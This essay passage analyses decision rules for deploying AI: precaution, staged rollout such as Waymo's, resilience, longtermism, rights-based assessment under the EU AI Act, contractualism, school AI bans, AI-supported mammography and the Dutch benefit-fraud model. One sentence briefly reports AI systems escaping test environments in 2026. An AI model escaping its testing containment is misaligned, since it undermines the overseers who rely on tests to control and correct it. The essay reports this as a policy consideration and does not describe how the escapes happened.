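The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Governments accepted roughly this version for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under the strong form, nobody should introduce a technology that might cause serious harm until they have shown it is safe.

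To use the weak form, a developer needs a credible account of how the harm could happen and an estimate of the downsides of prevention. It could then add safeguards against biological weapons before anyone had used a model to make one. But the weak form doesn't determine how strict the safeguards should be. A developer choosing between a filter that blocks 1% of legitimate biology questions and one that prevents more misuse but blocks 20% would still have to decide whether the extra protection justifies blocking more legitimate questions.

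The strong form gives a clearer answer, but often one that nobody can follow. Nobody can show that a scan-reading tool will do no harm over the next million years. Refusing the tool could also cause serious harm, since ten patients might die without it. If the hospital applied the strong form to both options, it could neither buy the tool nor refuse it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has developed this objection at length. Supporters could apply the principle only to new technologies, but a tumour missed by a tired radiologist is just as dangerous as one missed by the tool.

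In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified. They argue that a restriction needs a stronger justification when it rests on predicted harm, burdens toolmakers instead of the people who misuse their tools, or bypasses normal law-making. Their examples include the US government's attempt to limit encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

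The example shows that precaution can threaten large benefits, but encryption could not have started a pandemic. The strong form would be more defensible if it applied only where there is a credible route to an irreversible catastrophe. The hospital could then buy its scan reader, but a company whose model might help someone make a pandemic virus would have to show that its safeguards worked. Even this version can forbid every option, for instance if defenders need the same model to prevent an attack.

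### Keeping options open

A decision-maker can sometimes start small, learn from the results, and keep the ability to stop. Imagine a national health service considering new software with a 60% chance of working. Nationwide use would save 100 lives a year if the software works, but if it doesn't, a hidden fault would kill 200 people a year. Assume that a year of use in even a tenth of hospitals would reveal the fault.

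| Plan | Expected lives saved, year 1 | Expected lives saved, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the software | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Install it everywhere, with no way to withdraw it | −20 | −20 | −40 |
| Install it everywhere, and withdraw it if faulty | −20 | 60 | 40 |
| Try it in a tenth of hospitals, then decide | −2 | 60 | 58 |

The software would do more harm than good if the service had to commit to it permanently. The trial makes it worth having, because it lets the service use the software in the second year only if it works. A small trial is better than a national one here because it provides the same information while exposing fewer patients.

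Starting small is not always best. If the software had an 80% chance of working, installing it everywhere and withdrawing it if necessary would save 120 lives on average, compared with 84 for the trial. The trial's value also depends on how well it detects faults. In the original example, a trial that missed half of them would save only 18 lives.

The service can make this comparison without forecasting the next century. If it cannot estimate even the near-term probabilities, it could score each possible first decision by the share of acceptable long-run plans that would remain available afterwards. Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues proposed this measure in 1972, and Mogensen and Thorstad discuss it. If a hospital has ten acceptable ways to organise its future scan reading, and dismissing its radiologists would rule out seven, dismissal scores 0.3. The measure treats every plan as equally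 likely to be needed, so it does not avoid probabilities entirely.

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, is an example of how much a company can learn by expanding gradually. In February 2023, it published results from its first million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2023). Its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of average human drivers in the same areas.

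| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Human drivers would have about 0.2 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so Waymo's first million miles provided almost no evidence about whether its cars prevented such crashes. Over the full distance, human drivers would have had about 58 of these crashes, and Waymo had about 3. A city that had demanded this evidence before allowing any driverless cars would have made it impossible to collect.

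The results apply only to conditions like those in which the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and the figures for human drivers exclude motorways. Waymo does its own analysis, but it uses public crash reports so that other researchers can check its work.

Staged deployment works well for cars because their faults usually show up in separate crashes that each harm only a few people. It is much less informative about rare catastrophes. If an AI model answers a million requests without causing a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about three in a million per request. Stopping also becomes harder at each stage, as more people depend on the system.

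Governments can keep options open on a larger scale. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators have the resources to act early, expand their response if necessary, and adjust it as conditions change. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, while keeping as many long-term options as it can.

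### Resilience

A resilient organisation can limit the damage from a failure it did not predict. For example, a hospital that uses AI to read scans would keep enough radiologists to do the work without it, and would practise switching to them. The hospital doesn't need to know how likely the software is to fail, or whether the cause will be a bug, a cyberattack or the supplier's bankruptcy.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI policy should centre on resilience. They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects depend on how quickly people and organisations adapt, and contrast this view with the expectation of an uncontrollable superintelligence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

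They do not expect experts to settle this disagreement by estimating the probability of catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. The table applies this test to some of their examples.

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is coming |
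|---|---|---|
| Early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Openly released models | Helps by spreading power and giving defenders better tools | Could make a superintelligence harder to control |
| Limits on who can build or obtain powerful models | Harms by concentrating power | Could help to contain a superintelligence |

Narayanan and Kapoor call policies that help on either view "no regret". The name is too favorable, because resilience costs money that could do good elsewhere. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospitals, each could save two more patients a year if it stopped employing radiologists to check its software.

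Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions on access to AI models would be hard to enforce. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so a government would need ever more intrusive rules to stop them. They also argue that restrictions can make society more fragile. If everyone relies on a few models, one flaw affects everyone, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Windows. Defenders lose access to useful tools, and only a few companies' employees can study the best models closely. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA, which makes biological attacks harder whether or not the attackers use AI.

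Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 after the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), questioned whether AI was a normal technology. They describe him as arguing that AI's unexpected abilities justify letting governments stop companies from releasing dangerous products. They replied that restricting access to advanced AI might help briefly, but would gain a few months at most before openly available models caught up. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI does not depend on a scarce material such as enriched uranium. They want governments to use the time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids, and they admit that governments have so far done little of this.

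A longtermist can reply that resilience cannot repair an irreversible loss such as extinction. This is a strong objection to relying on recovery alone, but a weaker one to measures that prevent disasters, which Narayanan and Kapoor also count as resilience. Screening DNA orders, for example, could stop someone from making a pandemic virus.

The objection applies most strongly to open release. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can recall published weights, so a change of course would affect only later models.

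In 2025 they assumed that organisations would discover dangerous behaviour in minor tasks before trusting a system with important ones. The escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 weakened that assumption by showing that testing can itself cause harm.

Their recent writing makes more allowance for such dangers. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework is correct unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems repeatedly improving themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) support a broad range of defences, including alignment, but describe resilience as the most neglected part. Some people who reject their view of AI still agree with parts of their policy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, for instance, argues that because AI is so unusual, it is especially important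 not to slow down defensive uses while adversaries develop offensive ones.

### Which rules a longtermist could use

Moral philosophers distinguish between what makes an act right and how people should choose what to do. A longtermist could therefore hold that the best act is the one with the best expected long-run effects, but use a different rule to make decisions. Thorstad and Mogensen propose their heuristics as rules for making decisions, in answer to the objection that longtermism leaves people unable to decide or demands too much of them.

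Keeping options open is the easiest rule for a longtermist to adopt, since the trial in the health service example also has the highest expected value. Weak precaution and resilience that would help on any view of AI are also compatible with longtermism. Strong precaution conflicts with longtermism because it treats harm from a new technology as worse than equal harm from doing without it. Longtermists who take superintelligence seriously also have reason to oppose the open release of the most capable models.

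A longtermist can accept robust satisficing as a way to cope with unreliable probabilities, but not as an account of what makes an option best. Under this rule, improving an outcome that is already good enough does not count in an option's favor. A future with 10²⁴ people living good lives could therefore count for no more than one with 10¹⁴. The usual argument for strong longtermism depends on the larger future counting for more.

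Even as working methods, these rules are hard to justify by their long-run results, because nobody has evidence of those results. Thorstad and Mogensen can reply that a way of deciding may be rational without such evidence, just as Frank's was irrational even though it led him to the best shares. That would defend a longtermist against the charge of choosing irrationally, but it wouldn't show that the distant future will go better. The hospital can judge its trial by what happens to its patients, but a developer that restricts a model only for the sake of people in the distant future has no comparable way to find out whether it was right.

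## Decision rules based on rights, present evidence and local consent

Some critics of longtermism want AI policy to begin with the people who will soon use a system, their rights, and evidence of how AI is already affecting them. An organisation can ask these people what they think of its software, which it cannot do with people in the distant future.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out this position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. They agree that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks, but they object to strong longtermism, which lets far-future effects dominate present concerns. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that longtermists would rather discuss a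 hypothetical extinction than regulate the AI tools that hospitals, employers and public administrations already use.

Loi and colleagues argue that nobody can estimate far-future effects reliably, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm, and that it lets a few people decide for everyone. Any of these claims could be true without the others. CEPS also makes the claim about distraction, but focuses its criticism on how longtermists weigh costs and benefits.

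### Unreliable estimates

Loi and colleagues argue that expected value works best with frequencies from repeated trials, such as coin flips, whereas probabilities of an AI catastrophe are experts' opinions about something that has never happened. They also suspect that such estimates favour dangers with short, simple chains of causes. In their example of a more complicated danger, human rights violations weaken democracy, governments lose the ability to cooperate, and humanity cannot deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI.

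Longtermists can reply that every decision relies on some estimate, stated or not. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe has in effect judged that such spending isn't worthwhile. This reply is good for a government setting a budget, but weaker for the hospital, whose best guess about extinction could support either choice. The human rights example also gives longtermists a reason to protect those rights, and the probability in that example is at least as hard to estimate as the probability of an AI takeover.

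CEPS makes a different objection, that longtermists set the discount rate to zero. Policymakers discount future costs and benefits partly because money has other uses in the meantime, and partly because a predicted effect may never happen. But Greaves and MacAskill reject only one reason for discounting, that people's welfare matters less because it comes later. Their calculation already includes the chance that an effect never happens, so discounting for that chance would count it twice. Discounting lives at 3% a year would make one death today as bad as 19 deaths a century from now, or 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now.

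CEPS also accuses longtermists of caring about only one danger and one goal, the survival of the species. This is inaccurate because many longtermists work on pandemics, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes futures in which humanity survives in a dismal state. CEPS rightly points out that AI could reduce other dangers, for example by monitoring infectious diseases. An assessment of a deployment's risks should include those reductions.

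### Whether extinction crowds out present harm

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

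The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses in the study.

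| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occurred | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

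Only one of the seven ratings fell, and the larger third study did not reproduce the fall. Participants in that study thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They expected the two kinds of harm to matter about equally if either happened.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, overstates the result of this experiment when it concludes that the claim of distraction is simply untrue. Participants rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a ministry with a fixed budget or a parliament with limited time has to choose which harms to address. Five headlines may also have less effect than years of news coverage. The participants came from an online survey panel in two rich countries and were balanced for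 gender and political views but not otherwise representative.

Loi and colleagues are mainly concerned with money and political attention, which the experiment did not measure. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed to AI safety research. This funding does not show that the same donors would otherwise have paid to investigate biased software. CEPS offers one piece of evidence against the claim of distraction. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, alluded to extinction in a major 2023 speech, yet the AI Act that EU negotiators agreed on later that year still concentrated on systems already in use.

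People who want governments to be more careful with AI may do better by talking about present harm. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more.

### Whether a few people decide for everyone

Loi and colleagues argue that a policy of preventing human extinction favours moral views that are easy to put into numbers over views about dignity and justice, although it can look politically neutral because almost everyone opposes extinction. They also think the policy suits AI companies, because it directs attention to dangers that don't threaten their profits. They describe how its supporters gained influence, for instance through an Open Philanthropy fellowship that in 2022 placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four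 US senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* likewise argues that the fears of rich countries set the agenda, while places such as Kenya already deal with online misinformation campaigns.

The fellowship is evidence that longtermists had access to a senator, but not that they changed any law. Fears of catastrophe also do not always suit companies. Anthropic postponed some launches in 2026 because its safeguards were not good enough. Longtermists can add that their view is about what matters, not about who should decide. Häggström wants most of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about what people ought to do applies only when no serious moral constraint stands in the way, so it does not automatically permit violating someone's rights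 to benefit the far future.

These replies defend longtermism better than they defend current practice. In the autumn of 2026, a few executives decided which AI models to release or withhold, and the people who would bear the risks had no formal part in those decisions. They would have been excluded even if the executives had not known about longtermism. The remedy is a procedure that gives affected people some protection or some say.

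### Fundamental rights impact assessments

One such procedure is the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 of the EU AI Act. Fundamental rights include privacy, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and the right to a fair trial. Public bodies and private providers of public services must do the assessment before they first use an AI system that the Act lists as high-risk because of its purpose, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt. Any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, must also do one.

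The assessment has six parts:

1. how the organisation will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. which kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect;
4. what specific harms those people risk;
5. how humans will oversee the system;
6. what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The organisation must send the results to the national authority that supervises AI systems, and must update the results when circumstances change. It can reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case, including one by the system's supplier.

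The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force in July, postponed the duty until 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duty would not normally apply to the scan reader at all, because the Act treats it as high-risk for being a medical device, a category Article 27 does not cover.

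Article 27 requires organisations to look for harm but doesn't specify how much harm is too much. They don't have to consult the people affected or wait for the authority's approval. To turn the assessment into a decision rule, an organisation has to add a limit, such as refusing to use a system that discriminates, whatever the total benefit.

Suppose a bank receives loan applications from 100,000 people who could all repay. Of these, 90,000 belong to an ethnic majority and 10,000 to a minority. The table shows how many the bank would wrongly refuse under three options.

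| Option | Majority applicants wrongly refused | Minority applicants wrongly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current loan officers | 4% | 4% | 4,000 |
| Use new software alone | 1% | 10% | 1,900 |
| Use the software, and have staff review every decision | 2% | 3% | 2,100 |

Software alone makes the fewest mistakes, so a bank that counted only total mistakes would choose it. If the bank refused to treat the minority so much worse, it would pay for the review and accept 200 more wrongful refusals overall, because staff would also overturn some of the software's correct approvals. The third option still leaves a small gap between the groups, and the bank would have to decide whether that gap was within its limit.

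### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism gives a reason for choosing the review. Under this theory, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject every set of principles that permits it. In practice, a decision-maker compares the strongest complaint that any one person has against each option, without adding up different people's complaints.

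In the bank's case, a minority applicant can object that using software alone raises their chance of a wrongful refusal by seven percentage points compared with the review, while a majority applicant can object that the review raises theirs by one. The minority applicant has the stronger complaint, so the bank should pay for the review.

Refusing to add up people's complaints becomes less attractive as more people are affected. If the majority had 9 million members instead of 90,000, the review would cause about 89,000 more wrongful refusals than software alone, and contractualism would still favour the review.

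The hospital's decision is easier. Suppose its tool would save eleven of 10,000 patients but miss one fatal tumour that a radiologist would have found. Before anyone knows who these patients are, the tool improves everyone's chance of survival by one in 1,000, so nobody has reason to reject it. If the committee judges by outcomes instead, the patient who dies has as strong a complaint as each of the eleven would have had without the tool. Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break such a tie, which again favours the tool.

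Under contractualism, tiny risks to the far future also do not override the patients' interests. On the lowest population estimate, a one-in-ten-trillion rise in the risk of extinction was enough to cancel out the ten lives saved. But no future person loses more than a one-in-ten-trillion chance of living, while each patient's chance of survival rises by ten billion times as much. Many contractualists would also deny that people who never exist can have any complaint.

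The same reasoning can permit dangerous releases when a risk falls on everyone. Suppose the model that would save 1,000 of its 100 million users also added a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive. Each user's chance of survival would rise by one in 100,000, which is ten times the added risk to any one person. Contractualism would therefore permit the release, even though it would save 1,000 people and cause 8,000 deaths in expectation. Judging complaints by outcomes might avoid this result, but it could also forbid ordinary activities such as driving, which are certain to kill someone. A developer of frontier models therefore needs some way to add up small risks across people, whether or not it counts future generations.

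### Student use of AI in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, stopped most of their students from using generative AI. Both decisions followed campaigns by parents (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*), so they are useful examples of local decisions about deployment. The details below come from *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) for New York, and from *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale) and *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) for Los Angeles.

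| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The mayor and the schools chancellor | Senior administrators, without a vote of the school board |
| Students affected | Nearly 600,000, from age two to eighth grade | About 378,000, in all grades |
| Main reasons | Young children need teachers and practice with hard problems | AI is still emerging, and teaching should come first |
| What students can still use | Approved tools in some high school classes, and tools for students with particular needs | AI on their own devices, outside their school accounts |
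| Length | One school year, then a review | The current school year, while a board committee considers a longer-term policy |

Neither district asked each family for its consent. In New York, the schools department collected views from families, teachers and students in the spring, and an elected mayor then took responsibility for the policy. Campaigners got one year instead of the two they had asked for. In Los Angeles, the school board had voted in June to limit screen time and set up a committee to recommend rules on AI. At the committee's first meeting, members learned that administrators had already blocked the tools. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium rewrote their speeches to thank the district.

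The Los Angeles parents who spoke got what they wanted, but the procedure was poor. Elected board members had not discussed the block, and families who wanted their teenagers to use AI at school had no chance to object. Nick Melvoin, a board member, did not oppose the decision but said he was uncomfortable that the board had not made it.

Legal rights also limit what local consent can decide. Some students with disabilities have an individual plan that includes assistive technology, and New York must provide it regardless of its AI policy. A student with severe cerebral palsy, for example, may type with software that tracks eye movements.

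The evidence on how AI affects learning was thin. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit (New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026)). The lack of such studies does not show that AI harms students. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes mixed research, with some studies finding that AI tutors improve learning and others linking AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. Education Week has reported on a review that found fatal flaws in recent meta-analyses that had rated AI highly.

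With evidence this weak, a temporary ban is reasonable, because a year without AI tutors is unlikely to do a child lasting damage. Both districts have also reconsidered a ban before. They blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but within months New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules (Mills Rodrigo 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

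New York's ban is not well designed to produce better evidence. The district promised to study its effects, and a coalition of students, parents, staff and experts will make recommendations in April 2027. But the ban covers every school up to eighth grade, so the district can't compare these students with similar students of its own who still use AI. The district also introduced limits on screen time in the same year, which makes it hard to tell what caused any change in results. The pilots allow at most 50,000 high school students to use one of five tools, usually for less than an hour a week. High schools apply to take part, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, and those that apply may differ from the rest. The city could learn more by choosing the pilot schools at random and by running a small trial with seventh and eighth graders whose parents agree.

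### People outside the procedure

These rules protect people a decision-maker can identify. Article 27 covers groups that a system is likely to affect "in the specific context" of its use. A bank could include next year's applicants, but not people who will live in a thousand years. A vote of parents also leaves out children not yet born, and contractualism gives those children little weight when their existence depends on the decision.

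Harms that build up across many deployments, like those in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, can also escape notice. A thousand agencies could each report truthfully that their own software poses little danger, even if together they left the country unable to govern without such software. The EU procedure partly addresses this because the assessments go to national authorities, which could compare them. For the comparison to be useful, the authorities would need to ask how many organisations rely on the same supplier and whether those organisations could still work without it. The six required parts of the assessment do not clearly cover either question.

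Local consent works worst when risks cross borders. For example, a country of 10 million people might vote on whether a company may publish the weights of a model that would save 100 lives there each year but add a yearly one-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 1% of the world's population. The expected toll of that risk is about 800 deaths a year worldwide, only about one of them in that country. Its citizens could have good reasons to approve the release, even though almost all the expected deaths would be among people who had no vote.

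### Representing future generations

A local procedure could include someone who speaks for future people. A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies, including the boards that run hospitals, to consider the long-term effects of their actions. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review their decisions and make recommendations but has no veto. Such a role is compatible with a rights-based approach, since Loi and colleagues themselves want today's decisions to leave behind institutions that can cope with whatever happens.

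A representative for future people could not have votes in proportion to their number, because the representative would then win every vote. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population estimate, future people outnumber people alive today by more than 12,000 to one. Giving the representative one seat on a committee, or requiring the committee to answer the representative's questions in writing, would make sure that someone raised future people's interests without outvoting everyone else.

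Anyone representing future people would also struggle to know what to say for them. Nobody can tell whether people in the year 3000 would want a hospital to buy an AI system that reads medical scans. Future people also can't dismiss a representative who gets their interests wrong, or defend one the government finds inconvenient. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after its first five-year term.

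A representative would be most useful on questions about the next few decades. In the hospital, these include whether trainees will still learn to read scans and whether the contract lets the hospital change supplier. A representative of children who will start school in the 2030s could ask New York to run a better trial, so that the city knows more about AI and learning by the time they arrive. In both cases, the representative would mostly take a longer view of interests that patients and parents already have.

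A representative for future people could do more at a national regulator, because the regulator can require safeguards on the most capable models and see the combined effect of many deployments. The representative could press the regulator to consider permanent losses that voters might neglect, but would still have to judge whether a particular release made those losses more or less likely, with no better evidence than the regulator has.

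## Three deployment decisions under each approach

Swedish hospitals have had to decide whether to use AI to help read mammograms. The Dutch tax authority let a risk model choose which families to check for benefit fraud, and the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of one of the world's most capable models. This section applies four approaches to each decision: longtermist expected value, a rule that needs no long-range forecast, an assessment of people's rights, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The rule is to reject any option that would have unacceptable results in a plausible near future, then prefer one that people can reverse. Cost-benefit analysis adds up the effects on people over a few years or decades, usually giving later effects less weight.

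### AI in breast-cancer screening

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, and two radiologists normally read each one. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace some of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1–9, and two read each one that scored 10.

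The first four rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The rest come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which reports the final results after two years of follow-up, and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are cancers doctors diagnose between screenings, after a mammogram that seemed normal.

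| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
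| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would be acceptable, so the trial shows that AI support met that standard, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

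The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists might have found many of the others at a later screening, so those women may have gained earlier treatment, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm, making treatment unnecessary. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or such overdiagnosis.

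For a cost-benefit analysis, *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) modelled 1,000 women who attend screening every two years from age 40 to 74. It measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. The table compares standard screening with three ways of using AI.

| Who reads the mammograms | Life years gained per 1,000 women | Change in screening costs |
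|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists for scores of 8–10, one for the rest | 10.8 | €552 more |
| One radiologist for all | 8.8 | €8,439 less |
| One radiologist for scores of 8–10, AI alone for the rest | 5.2 | €29,376 less |

The first option also saves about €60,000 in cancer treatment, so AI appears to improve health and save money. The true health gain is probably smaller than the model's estimate, because the model assumes that every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have become an interval cancer. Interval cancers therefore fall by about half in the model, compared with 12% in MASAI. Even with no health gain, AI would free about 400 hours of radiologists' time per 1,000 women at almost no extra cost. The verdict is to adopt, and it depends on the value of earlier detection and of radiologists' time.

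The same figures support keeping a radiologist for every mammogram. Leaving low-scoring mammograms to AI alone saves about €30,000 compared with the first option, but loses 5.6 life years. Lyth and colleagues use a threshold of €50,000 per life year, at which the radiologists would be worth their cost even if they saved only 0.6 life years.

A rights-based assessment also favours adoption, provided no group of women does worse. Gommers and colleagues found that the share of cancers detected improved consistently across age and breast density. A hospital whose patients differ from those in southwest Sweden would need to check its own results.

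The forecast-free rule favours adopting the software in stages. England is doing this on a large scale, with a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If a hospital that screens 25,000 women a year waited for the results, it would miss or delay about 105 diagnoses over the three years, on MASAI's figures. Starting with some of its patients would be better than waiting, as long as the hospital could go back to two radiologists.

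Longtermist expected value adds little to the hospital's decision. Lyth and colleagues' figures imply that a programme for 50,000 women would gain about 540 life years, or roughly nine 60-year lifetimes. A change in extinction risk of one in 11 trillion would outweigh that gain on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population estimate, but the hospital has no basis for judging whether adopting the system would raise or lower the risk. It should adopt the system if the unknown effects cancel out. Otherwise, this approach doesn't settle the decision.

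Long-run considerations are more relevant to the terms of adoption, because hospitals could gradually become unable to work without AI. The evidence on lost skills is limited but worth taking seriously. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. The study compared two three-month periods, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. In a small experiment, the share of cancers that breast-screening readers found fell from 71% to 39% when AI had missed the cancer.

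A hospital could protect these skills by having two radiologists read 5% of mammograms without AI. On MASAI's figures, this would add about 2,300 readings per 50,000 women, or €6,000 at Lyth and colleagues' prices. The hospital could also use these readings to check whether the software was getting worse.

The hospital should be able to switch supplier too, partly because the licence costs about as much as the readings it replaces. Any replacement or update would need testing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version of one product gave the highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. If a hospital assigned a second radiologist only to the highest scores, such an update would change the share of cancers that get a second reading. All these terms benefit patients within a few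 years. A longtermist might want to take them further, for example by double reading 20% of mammograms instead of 5%, but would have no way to calculate the right amount.

### Fraud detection in Dutch childcare benefits

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim back much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays this benefit in advance and recovers it from parents who were not entitled. In 2013, amid public anger about organised benefit fraud, the authority began using a model to choose which applications officials should check. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that officials were not told why an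 application had scored highly.

A model like this can reinforce its own bias. Suppose there are 90,000 applications from citizens and 10,000 from non-citizens, and 5% in each group contain mistakes. If officials check 1% of citizens' applications and 3% of non-citizens', they will find 45 mistakes among citizens and 15 among non-citizens, or 0.5 and 1.5 per 1,000 applications. A new model that treated unchecked applications as correct would estimate that non-citizens were three times as likely to make mistakes.

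A check could lead to a demand for tens of thousands of euros over a small shortfall or a missing document. This was because, for years, the authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs lost the whole benefit. The authority also refused payment plans to many parents it accused of acting deliberately or with gross negligence. Officials also investigated everyone who used particular childcare agencies, so the model was not the only way families came under suspicion.

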